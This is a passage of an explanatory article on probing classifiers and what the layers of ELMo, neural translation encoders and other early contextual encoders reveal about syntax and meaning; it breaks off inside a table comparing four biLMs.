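# What the layers of ELMo and other early contextual encoders know about language

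## What is a contextual word representation, and how can one test what a layer contains?

ELMo (short for Embeddings from Language Models) is a neural network that turns every word of a sentence into vectors, lists of numbers that other language software can take as input. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained it only to predict the neighbouring word in news text, without giving it a grammar or a dictionary. In 2018 and 2019, several research groups studied how much grammar and meaning the network had learned, and in which layers. Their main tool was the probe, a small classifier that predicts a linguistic label such as "noun" or "verb" from the network's vectors. Probes have stayed in use longer than ELMo, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still covers them and how to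 check their scores.

### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Before ELMo, most language software relied on static embeddings. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn from a large body of text which words tend to occur near each other, and store one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Words that occur near similar words end up with similar vectors.

A static embedding gives each word one vector, however many uses the word has. Peters and colleagues take "play" as their example. Its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors include "playing", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", a mixture of nouns and verbs mostly related to sport, with none related to theatre. The vector for "play" is the same whether the text is about a shortstop's play or a Broadway play, so any program that uses it has to distinguish the two senses by itself.

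A contextual representation is a vector for one occurrence of a word, computed from the whole sentence around it, so two occurrences of "play" in different contexts get different vectors. The pretrained network that computes these vectors is called the encoder, and each of its layers produces one vector per word.

### Language models and LSTMs

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence of $N$ words gives the probability of the sentence:

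$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Older models estimated word probabilities by counting short word sequences, which works poorly for rare sequences. *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2015) describes the neural alternative that ELMo builds on. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a vector called the hidden state from the new word's vector and the previous hidden state. Simple recurrent networks have difficulty learning links between distant words because the training signal tends to fade or explode as it passes back through many steps.

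The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, eases the problem with a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, and three gates. One step ends like this:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The sign $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Each gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the new word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new material $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state $h_t$. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 at some position in the cell over a stretch of the sentence, the number there stays almost unchanged. Training determines what that number represents.

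To predict the next word, the model uses the hidden state to compute a score for each word in the vocabulary. It then applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the final values are positive and add up to 1.

A second LSTM can also take the hidden states of the first as its input, word by word. Each LSTM in such a stack is a layer, and the prediction comes from the top layer.

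A model that runs from left to right has no access to the words that follow. ELMo therefore combines two, a forward model that predicts the next word and a backward model that predicts the previous one. Together they form a bidirectional language model, or biLM, and training makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Bigl(\log p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})+\log p(t_k\mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Bigr)$$

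"Bidirectional" is a slight overstatement, because neither model ever predicts a word from the context on both sides at once. The two models share their input layer and final softmax weights, but their LSTMs are separate.

### ELMo, layer by layer

The encoder starts from a word's spelling. It gives each character its own vector and slides 2,048 filters along the characters. In Kim and colleagues' design, each filter covers a fixed number of neighbouring characters, produces one number at each position, and passes on only the largest. A filter of width three might produce a high number whenever "ing" appears in the word. Two highway layers then recombine the 2,048 results. A highway layer computes new features but uses a gate to carry part of its input through unchanged. Finally, a linear projection reduces the result to 512 numbers.

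That is layer 0, which is computed from the word alone and not the rest of the sentence, so "play" gets the same vector in every sentence. In effect it is a static embedding built from letters, so even a word absent from the training text gets a vector.

Above it sit two LSTM layers in each direction. Every LSTM has 4,096 units, and a projection cuts its output to 512 numbers. A residual connection also adds the output of layer 1 to that of layer 2, so the upper layer modifies what the lower one computed and does not have to start afresh. At each word the encoder then joins the forward 512 numbers and the backward 512 end to end, which makes 1,024, a size that Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, kept when they built variants with other kinds of layer. (The two directions share layer 0, so joining its two halves just repeats the same 512 numbers.)

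When "play" appears in the middle of a sentence, the forward half of its vector depends on "play" and the words to its left, and the backward half depends on "play" and the words to its right. At layer 2, the model also uses the forward half to predict the word after "play" and the backward half to predict the word before it.

The training text came from *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013). Despite the title, it contains about 0.8 billion words, because they removed duplicate sentences from a collection of 2.9 billion words. The remaining sentences, roughly 30 million and mostly from news, are in random order, so ELMo could not learn from them how one sentence connects to the next. After ten passes through the text, the biLM reached an average perplexity of 39.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the average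 negative log probability per word, so this score is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely words.

### The scalar mix

Each word $k$ now has three vectors, $h_{k,0}$, $h_{k,1}$ and $h_{k,2}$. Earlier systems of this kind used only the top one. In the original ELMo paper, Peters and colleagues instead let every task learn its own weighted average of the layers, which later work calls a scalar mix:

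$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k^{task}=\gamma^{task}\sum_{j=0}^{2}s_j^{task}\,h_{k,j}$$

A softmax produces the weights $s_j$, so they are positive and add up to 1. For instance, raw values of 0, 1 and 0 become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The factor $\gamma$ scales the whole vector to suit the task. The encoder stays fixed during training, and the mix adds only four trainable numbers.

Mixing the layers is useful for building systems but less useful for finding out where information sits, because a classifier on top of the mix can draw on all three layers at once. The learned weights give a hint, but comparing the layers directly requires testing each one separately.

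### How a probe works

The word "probe" comes from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their classifiers to thermometers that are placed at many points in a network and take readings without changing what they measure. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to two earlier studies, from 2015, that trained classifiers on static word embeddings. In Belinkov's general formulation, an encoder $f$ produces a representation $f_l(x)$ of the input $x$ at layer $l$, and a probe $g$ maps that representation to a predicted property $\hat z$.

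To test a layer, the researcher freezes the encoder, runs it over text in which linguists have already labelled the words, and saves the vectors from that layer. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from those vectors and scores it on sentences it did not train on. The encoder must stay frozen because, if the classifier's errors could change it, it would start to learn the labels too, and the score would no longer measure what the encoder had learned from predicting words.

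The usual dataset for part-of-speech tagging is the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, which has about 50,000 sentences and 45 tags. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) uses the customary split of sections 2 to 21 for training, 22 for development and 23 for the final test. The score for this task is accuracy, the share of words given the right tag. Other tasks use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the classifier found).

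The simplest probe is linear. For a word with vector $h_i$, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

$$y_i\sim\mathrm{softmax}(Ah_i+b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per label, and $b$ holds one constant per label. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, with one hidden layer puts an extra step in between:

$$y_i\sim\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_2\,g(W_1h_i)\bigr)$$

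Here $g$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula omits the constants for brevity. With 1,024 input numbers and 45 tags, the linear probe has 46,125 trainable numbers. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer gives each word only three values and that there are only three tags. In "a Broadway play" the vector for "play" is $h=(1,\,-0.5,\,2)$. Training has produced these weights:

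| Tag | Weights (row of $A$) | Constant $b$ | Score for $h$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| verb | −0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| adjective | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.06 |

The noun score is $1\times1+0\times(-0.5)+0.5\times2=2$. The softmax exponentiates the three scores to 7.39, 1.65 and 0.61 and divides each by their sum, 9.64, which gives "noun" a probability of 0.77. The probe correctly predicts "noun". During training, the penalty for this word would be $-\ln 0.77$, about 0.27, and the procedure would adjust $A$ and $b$ slightly to lower it.

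In "they play chess" the same layer gives "play" a different vector, say $(-1,\,1.5,\,1)$. The same weights now produce scores of −0.5, 3 and 1.5, and the probe predicts "verb" with a probability of 0.80. A static embedding has the same vector for "play" in both sentences, so a probe trained on it would give the same answer for both and get at least one wrong.

### Why researchers preferred a weak probe

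Imagine a layer in which verbs are exactly the words whose first two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same sign. No linear probe can pick them out, because no weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ tracks whether their signs agree. An MLP with four hidden units can do it perfectly. With $g$ as the ReLU again, the quantity

$$g(x_1+x_2)+g(-x_1-x_2)-g(x_1-x_2)-g(x_2-x_1)$$

is positive when the signs match and negative when they differ. But has the encoder marked the verbs in that case, or has the probe worked them out?

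The worry grows as probes get stronger. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Alain and Bengio use information theory to make the related point that a whole layer cannot hold more information about the input than the input itself, since each layer computes its output from the layer below. (One word's vector can hold more than it did a layer down, because an LSTM adds information from neighbouring words.) Processing can, however, make the information easier to use. As an example, they compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image, where only the photograph is useful to someone who needs to run away.

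Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, chose a linear probe because they wanted to know what a classifier can extract easily. But a linear probe can miss a useful property that the vectors encode in a non-linear form. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a low score may therefore mean either that the vectors lack the information or that the probe lacks the capacity to extract it. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues favor the most complex probe, on the grounds that it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That seems right if the question is about quantity. Most of the work on ELMo's layers was about how accessible the information is, and a weak probe is better for measuring that.

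Papers used different probe designs, though, so their scores are not directly comparable. Zhang and Bowman, for example, used an MLP with 1,000 hidden units.

### The labels

The tasks range from properties of single words to relations across a sentence. A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical class. In Zhang and Bowman's example, "Soon she was running the office", "office" is a singular noun. A CCG supertag (from combinatory categorial grammar) is a much finer tag that shows how a word combines with its neighbours. "Running" gets the tag (S\NP)/NP, which means it takes a noun phrase on its right and then one on its left to make a sentence. The standard data has 1,327 supertags, and a sentence's supertags nearly determine its parse.

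*What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) briefly defines most of the others. A constituent is a group of words that forms a unit in the phrase structure, such as the verb phrase "is a global brand". A dependency is a labelled grammatical link between two words, such as the one between a verb and its subject. A named entity is a span that refers to a particular person, place, organisation or the like, such as "Disney". A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher and John is the one pushed. Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing, as "Obama" and "the former president" can in a suitable text. A word sense is one of the meanings a dictionary lists for a word, as with the two kinds of play mentioned earlier.

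Several of these labels belong to a pair of words. For these, Liu and colleagues give the probe both vectors and their element-by-element product. The product lets even a linear probe detect whether the two vectors have the same sign at some position, which it could not do above. Tenney and colleagues designed a classifier that also handles longer spans, and called the method edge probing.

### What to compare a score with

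Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score is nearly meaningless on its own, because a classifier can tag much of English without any context. Many words have one part-of-speech tag that covers most of their uses; "the", for example, is practically always a determiner.

The lexical baseline measures how well a probe does from the word alone. It is the same probe trained on layer 0, where the vector doesn't depend on context. The gap between its score and the score at a higher layer shows what context contributes. Liu and colleagues instead train their baseline probe on GloVe vectors, and Zhang and Bowman assign each word the tag it had most often in the training data. The GloVe baseline isolates the effect of context less well, because GloVe vectors also differ from ELMo's in training method and training text.

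A second baseline controls for the architecture. Even an LSTM with random weights mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can exploit that mixture. A random encoder has the same structure as the real one but untrained contextual weights, so the gap in probe performance between the two isolates what pretraining added. Tenney and colleagues keep ELMo's trained layer 0 and replace every weight above it with random orthonormal matrices. The untrained ELMo of Liu and colleagues is a weaker baseline because layer 0 is random too, so a trained model may beat it only by having a better layer 0.

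In another invented example, suppose a probe scores 95 on some layer, while the lexical baseline scores 88 and a random encoder that keeps the trained layer 0 scores 92. Of the seven points that context adds, four come from the architecture and three from training the contextual layers. Neither baseline directly measures how much the probe can memorise about individual words. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks with random labels to measure this.

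## What did the first layer-by-layer tests find?

The idea that a network's lower layers hold word form and its upper layers hold meaning is older than ELMo and came from machine translation research. A neural translation system has an encoder, which turns each word of the source sentence into one vector per layer, and a decoder, which produces the translation from those vectors one word at a time. The encoder gets no grammatical labels during training, so researchers can freeze it and probe its layers as they would a language model's.

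In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight tested the layers of a translation encoder on English source sentences. Properties of single words were easier to predict from lower layers, while properties that depend on the structure of the whole sentence were easier to predict from higher layers. Two later studies examined translation encoders more closely, one for word structure and the other for word meaning.

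### Word structure in translation encoders

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained two-layer LSTM systems on TED talks and probed them with an MLP. The probe predicted parts of speech and also full morphological tags, which add details such as person, number, case and tense. For systems that translated into English and built their word vectors from letters, the accuracies were:

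| Source language and label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, part of speech | 92.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| French, part of speech | 92.9 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| German, full morphology | 88.8 | 91.2 | 90.5 |

For every language except Czech, layer 1 scored between 2.4 and 3.2 points higher than layer 0, and layer 2 scored between 0.3 and 0.7 points lower than layer 1. The paper prints 79.1 for layer 1 and 80.6 for layer 2 in Czech, but these two numbers are probably swapped. Its text reports that layer 1 always scored highest, and its main results, which match layer 2 for German and French, give 79.1 for Czech.

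The form of the input mattered much more than the choice of layer. In the Arabic-to-English system, switching from one learned vector per word to vectors built from letters raised part-of-speech accuracy from 89.6% to 95.4%. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew system, the same switch raised accuracy by 37.6 points on words absent from the training text. ELMo also builds its input vectors from letters, so some of its tagging accuracy presumably comes from spelling.

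Adding the second layer improved translation even though that layer was worse for tagging. For Arabic to Hebrew, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose by 1.11 points with word input and by 0.56 with letter input. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the higher layer probably concentrates on word meaning, but this was a guess because none of their labels measured meaning.

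They also ran a small test on the decoder that is relevant to ELMo. A decoder uses its vector for the current word to predict the next one, as ELMo's forward model does. A probe of this vector identified the current word's part of speech with 72% to 94% accuracy, but the next word's with only 36% to 54%. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because several parts of speech can often follow a given word. Still, a vector used to predict the next word can mostly describe the current one, so it is reasonable to probe ELMo's top layer for information about the word at that position.

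### Part of speech against semantic tags

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2017) added a test of meaning in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, using 66 semantic tags that make distinctions part-of-speech tags don't. For example, "herself" is a pronoun in both "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", but its semantic tag is "reflexive" in the first and "emphasis" in the second. The tags also separate people from places among proper names, and "every" from "no" among determiners.

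The encoders had four LSTM layers and learned to translate English United Nations documents into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian or Chinese. Some read only left to right, and others read in both directions. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five target languages. The first column of scores is for the most-frequent-tag baseline, which ignores context.

| Encoder and label | Most frequent tag | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
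|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, part of speech | 92.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| One direction, semantic tag | 82.0 | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Both directions, part of speech | 92.0 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Both directions, semantic tag | 82.0 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

Part-of-speech accuracy peaks at layer 1 and semantic tagging accuracy peaks at layer 4 (tied with layer 3 in the last row), so the averages fit the expected order. But the differences are tiny. From layer 1 to layer 4 of the one-directional encoder, part-of-speech accuracy falls by 0.1 points and semantic tagging accuracy rises by 0.4. Letting the encoder also read the rest of the sentence added 3.5 points to semantic tagging accuracy at layer 1, far more than three extra layers did. In part-of-speech tagging, the one-directional encoder was on average only about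 as accurate as the most-frequent-tag baseline.

Some systems also differed from the averages. With Spanish or French as the target language, part-of-speech accuracy was highest at layer 4, not layer 1. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that these languages are similar enough to English for the upper layers to keep grammatical categories that carry over. With Chinese, semantic accuracy was 87.7% at both layers. For the other four languages, the semantic gain was statistically significant, but in a test set of 265,500 words, a gap of 0.4 points, or about 1,000 words, can easily be significant. The significance test also resampled predictions on the same test words, so it doesn't show whether an encoder trained from a different random start would have the same gap.

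The results for individual tags are more informative than the averages. Tags for discourse relations gained most from the upper layers. At layer 4 the probe could often tell an "and" that joins two clauses from one that joins two words, and a comma that introduces an apposition from an ordinary comma, pairs it had confused at layer 1. Such distinctions usually require a lot of surrounding text. Accuracy on modality and negation tags fell in the upper layers, probably because these tags cover a few mostly unambiguous words, such as "must" and "not", that a classifier can memorise. Named entities showed no significant gain, though they are surely a matter of meaning.

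### Near and far

These exceptions suggest that the upper layers may help with distant context more than with meaning as such. The best evidence comes from a later, larger article by much of the same team, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019). The team gave a classifier the vectors of two grammatically linked words and had it name the link. In four-layer encoders, layer 4 was best at this for every language pair except the one with the French encoder, where layer 3 was best. Layer 1 was again best for morphology.

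Accuracy at layer 4 was as much as 20% to 25% higher than at layer 1 for links such as those between a main verb and a dependent clause, or between the two halves of a conjunction. It hardly improved for links between a noun and its determiner or a verb and its auxiliary, since these words usually stand close together. As the two linked words moved further apart, accuracy fell by up to 25% in the lower layers but by less than 5% in the upper layers.

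Semantic links also improved more when the linked words were farther apart. Accompaniment, as in "He works without his glasses", was among the links that improved most, and its linked words were 6.9 words apart on average. The link between a word like "almost" and the quantity it modifies was among those that improved least, and it spans only 1.9 words on average. Both links are semantic, so the difference is hard to explain by saying that lower layers handle syntax and higher layers handle meaning.

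Stacking layers does not produce the improvement by itself. In encoders with untrained weights, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 0, but accuracy dropped sharply at each higher layer. Belinkov and colleagues also got their best results, for both morphology and syntax, by joining the vectors of all four layers. The other layers therefore held useful information that the best single layer lacked, or at least made such information easier to extract.

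Other researchers had built a similar order into networks. In *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers*, Søgaard and Goldberg (2016) trained one recurrent network both to tag parts of speech and to do a harder syntactic task. Training the tagging at the innermost layer was consistently better than training it at the outermost. A later network was trained on five tasks at successively deeper layers, from part-of-speech tagging to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Such results show that the order is a good design for a network with labelled data, but not that a network would develop it without being designed to.

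### Four kinds of training, four levels of the parse tree

Would a language model, which never sees a translation, develop the same order? Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, compared four LSTM networks with different training tasks: a dependency parser, a semantic role labeller, an English-to-German translation encoder and a bidirectional language model. Each provided four contextual layers. (The role labeller has eight layers that alternate in direction, and Blevins and colleagues joined them in pairs.)

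Blevins and colleagues trained probes to predict a word's part of speech and the types of the three smallest phrases that contain it, given only the word's vector. In "The cat sat on the mat", the word "mat" is a noun. Its parent, the smallest constituent around it, is the noun phrase "the mat". Its grandparent is the prepositional phrase "on the mat", and its great-grandparent is the verb phrase "sat on the mat". They used a separate probe with 300 hidden units for each layer and label, and trained the probes on text that was not in the networks' training data.

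The best layer for each label, with its accuracy in brackets, was:

| Network | Part of speech | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parser | 0 (99.9) | 3 (93.8) | 4 (82.5) | 4 (71.8) |
| Semantic role labeller | 1 (90.6) | 2 (88.9) | 3 (75.5) | 3 (64.5) |
| Translation encoder | 1 (92.7) | 3 (90.9) | 4 (77.8) | 4 (67.5) |
| Language model | 2 (93.6) | 2 (92.3) | 2 (78.6) | 2 (64.2) |

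The parser's 99.9 at layer 0 means little, because the parser receives the correct part-of-speech tags as input. Otherwise, the first three rows fit the paper's title well, since the probe predicts labels higher in the tree best from deeper layers. Blevins and colleagues suggest that each layer may build something more abstract from the simpler syntax found by the layer below.

They report this match between the depth of the layer and the height of the label "in every case". For the language model, the one network of the four that resembles ELMo, it is not there. All four labels peak at layer 2. Its full scores give a more interesting picture than the peaks do:

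| Label | Most frequent label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 |

In the language model, 65% of the total gain in score from layer 0 to layer 2 is already present at layer 1 for part of speech, compared with 54% for the parent constituent, 39% for the grandparent and 21% for the great-grandparent. The layers therefore follow a kind of order, in which part of speech becomes easy to read early and larger constituents depend much more on the second layer. A list of the best layer for each task doesn't show this order because it leaves out how quickly each score rises.

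A larger constituent also covers more words, so this finding is ambiguous in the same way as the translation results. The second layer may build on syntax from the first, or it may just collect information from more distant words.

To explain why accuracy falls above the peak, Blevins and colleagues propose that the upper layers of the language model and the role labeller replace syntax with whatever their task requires. Higher layers can evidently make simple facts about a word much harder to recover. The drop is most extreme in the role labeller, where part-of-speech accuracy falls from 90.6% at layer 1 to 53.9% at layer 4, far below the 88.0% that a probe could get by memorising one tag per word.

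In a second experiment, Blevins and colleagues gave a probe two words from a sentence and asked whether a dependency connects them directly. Half the pairs were connected and half were random, so guessing would score 50%. GloVe vectors also scored 50%. The language model scored 62% at layer 0, then 74%, 78%, 80% and 73% at layers 1 to 4. The translation encoder, which had needed its top layer for large constituents, did best at layer 1 with 73% and scored 63% at the layers above. Blevins and colleagues don't explain this reversal, but it is a reason not to assign "syntax" as a whole to any one depth.

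At layer 2, the language model came close to the dependency parser on all three constituent labels, scoring 92.3 against the parser's 93.5 on the parent label. This is impressive for a network trained without syntactic labels, but the comparison is rough because the two models differ in training text, vector size and design. The experiment does show that the language model's layers contain a good deal of accessible syntax, since labels predicted from them were much more accurate than each word's most frequent label.

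### ELMo's own two tests

In the original ELMo paper, Peters and colleagues ran one test of syntax and one of meaning on each of ELMo's two contextual layers. For comparison, they ran both tests on CoVe, an earlier system that takes its contextual representations from a two-layer translation encoder.

The syntax test used a linear probe to tag parts of speech in Wall Street Journal text. The test of meaning was word sense disambiguation, which means choosing the right dictionary sense for a word in a sentence. The senses came from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. Peters and colleagues ran the encoder over SemCor, a collection of texts whose words are labeled with WordNet senses, and averaged the vectors of all the occurrences of each sense. They then classified each new occurrence of a word by picking the sense whose average was nearest to its vector, which required no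 trained classifier. For words that never appeared in SemCor, they used the first sense in WordNet.

The word "play" shows why this can work. When it appeared in a sentence about baseball, the nearest SemCor vector came from a sentence praising a player's "all-round excellent play". When it appeared in a sentence about Broadway, the nearest vector came from a sentence about actors with roles in "a successful play".

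| Encoder | Part of speech, layer 1 | Part of speech, layer 2 | Word sense, layer 1 | Word sense, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 97.3 | 96.8 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| CoVe | 93.3 | 92.8 | 59.4 | 64.7 |

The part-of-speech scores are accuracies, and the word-sense scores are F1. Always choosing the first sense in WordNet gives an F1 of 65.9, so CoVe does worse than this simple rule at both layers. The best dedicated systems in the comparison reached 97.8 for part of speech and 70.1 for word sense.

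For both encoders, layer 1 gives better part-of-speech tagging and layer 2 gives better word sense disambiguation. Peters and colleagues concluded that lower layers represent syntax better and higher layers represent meaning better, which agrees with the work on translation. This became the standard description of ELMo, based on gaps between the layers of 0.5 points in tagging and 1.6 points in disambiguation.

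The half-point gap between layers 1 and 2 in part-of-speech tagging amounts to some 270 of the roughly 54,000 words in the customary test section. Both layers are also within about a point of the best tagger, which leaves little room for a difference to show. The gap looks bigger when measured in errors, which rise by nearly a fifth, from 2.7% to 3.2%. But layer 2 still supports excellent tagging, so this evidence doesn't show that it has lost syntax. Hewitt and Liang later questioned whether the half point reflects knowledge of parts of speech at all.

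The word-sense gap deserves somewhat more weight. Layer 1 beats the first-sense rule by 1.5 points and layer 2 by 3.1, so the second layer roughly doubles ELMo's advantage. The fallback also hides part of the difference, because both layers give the same answer for every word missing from SemCor. CoVe's second layer also beats its first, by 5.3 points. But Peters and colleagues give no score for layer 0 in either test, so it is unclear how much of each result comes from context.

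Even if both gaps are real, two layers are too few to establish a hierarchy, because each task can only come out better at one layer or the other. If a coin toss decided the better layer for each task, ELMo would show the expected result one time in four. CoVe's agreement makes pure chance less likely, but it adds no levels to the order.

Because ELMo has only two contextual layers, the tests also cannot separate the effect of a layer's height from the effect of its closeness to the output. Layer 2 is also the last layer before the softmax that predicts a word. In the four-layer language model of Blevins and colleagues, part-of-speech accuracy rose from the first layer to the second and fell only after that. ELMo's small drop at layer 2 may therefore come from its closeness to the output rather than from a gradual move from syntax to meaning. The residual connection between the two layers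 is another reason to expect them to be similar.

Results on one syntactic task and one semantic task are weak evidence about syntax and meaning in general. Neighbouring words usually determine a word's part of speech, while the clue to its sense may be further away, so ELMo's results fit a division of layers between nearby and distant context as well as they fit the usual division between syntax and meaning.

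### ELMo in other languages

All the ELMo results so far concern English. In *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders*, Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues tested separate ELMo models for English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. For each model they probed layer 0, the two LSTM layers and the average of all three.

Ravishankar and colleagues used nine tasks that test for properties of whole sentences. Some cover surface properties, such as the sentence's length or whether it contains a particular word. Others cover structure, such as the depth of the parse tree or whether two neighbouring words or two joined clauses have been swapped. The rest cover the tense of the main verb, whether its subject and object are singular or plural, and whether a random word has replaced one of the originals. They averaged the word vectors to get one vector per sentence,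 then passed it to an MLP with 50 hidden units.

The contextual layers did noticeably better than layer 0, most clearly at detecting swapped words. That result follows from the design, because layer 0 ignores context and its average does not change when two words trade places. A probe on layer 0 could not have detected the swap however good the encoder was.

Ravishankar and colleagues found the differences between the two LSTM layers "relatively murkier". Sentence length was harder to predict from the higher layers, which they saw as consistent with the view that these layers tend to encode meaning. Averaging all three layers seemed to help with a few tasks, such as detecting swapped clauses, but they doubted that the difference was meaningful.

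The study was in any case poorly suited to finding an order. Averaging over a sentence blurs the details of individual words, where the small gaps in the English tests had appeared. The structural labels came from automatic parsers of uneven quality, and for Turkish and Finnish there was often too little text to fill the datasets. The supposedly semantic tasks also depend less on meaning than their name suggests. As Ravishankar and colleagues point out, tense and number tend to show in the form of the words, so a probe can often get them right from word endings alone.

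## Does the order of layers depend on whether the network is recurrent, convolutional or attention-based?

All the networks in the previous section were recurrent, so the order of their layers could be a by-product of recurrence. To test this, Peters and colleagues trained recurrent, convolutional and attention-based biLMs on the same text for *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, and ran the same tests on every contextual layer. They concluded that all three kinds learn the same hierarchy, with word form at layer 0, local syntax in the lower contextual layers and longer-range meaning, such as coreference, in the upper ones. The scores for individual layers support some parts of this conclusion much better than others.

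### How each network reaches earlier words

In a forward LSTM, a word's vector gets all its information about earlier words through the running state. If "government" comes ten words before "it", the network updates that state ten times on the way, and each update can overwrite part of what the state held.

A convolutional network has no running state. Each layer computes a word's vector from a fixed window of vectors in the layer below, and in a forward language model the window holds the word itself and a few words before it. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, add a gate to each layer:

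$$h_l(X)=(X*W+b)\otimes\sigma(X*V+c)$$

Here $X$ holds the vectors from the layer below, and $*$ means sliding a set of filters along the sentence. The first bracket computes new features from each window of vectors. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the second bracket into values between 0 and 1, which set how much of each feature the layer passes on, much as the output gate does in an LSTM.

The filters in the convolutional biLM are four words wide, so layer 1 covers the current word and the three before it. Each further layer adds three words, so layer $l$ covers $3l+1$ words and the top layer, layer 16, covers 49. According to Dauphin and colleagues, the average sentence in the training corpus has 20 words, so the top layer can cover most sentences completely, but the lower layers cannot. The biLM follows the design in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* by Gehring, Auli and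 colleagues (2017), who point out that nearby words interact in the lower layers of such a network and distant words in the higher ones. Part of the order from local to long-range is therefore built into the network before training starts.

The third kind of network is the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its main operation is self-attention. From each word's vector, a layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with the keys of all the words it may use, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

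$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold one query, key and value per word, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query for "it" gives scaled products of 2 with "government", 0 with "said" and 1 with "it" itself. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. About two-thirds of the weight then falls on "government", and the calculation is the same whether that word is two or twenty words away. (A weighted sum ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues add a vector for each position to the input.)

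Each layer of the Transformer biLM runs eight such operations in parallel and then passes each word's result through a small feed-forward network. Peters and colleagues masked all later words in the forward model and all earlier words in the backward model, so that neither model could use the words it had to predict.

A "layer" is a different unit in each of the three networks. An LSTM layer updates its state one word at a time, and its vector can draw on everything to the left. A self-attention layer can also draw on everything to the left, but it does so with one weighted sum per head. The first convolutional layer can draw on only four words.

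### Four biLMs of similar skill

Two of the four models compared are LSTMs, including the original two-layer ELMo. All four have vectors the same size as ELMo's and residual connections between their contextual layers.

| biLM | Contextual layers | Perplexity | Parameters in contextual layers (millions) | Parameters below them (millions) | Time per sentence (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 39.7 | 76 | 18 | 44 |
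| LSTM | 4 | 37.5 | 151 | 2 | 85 |
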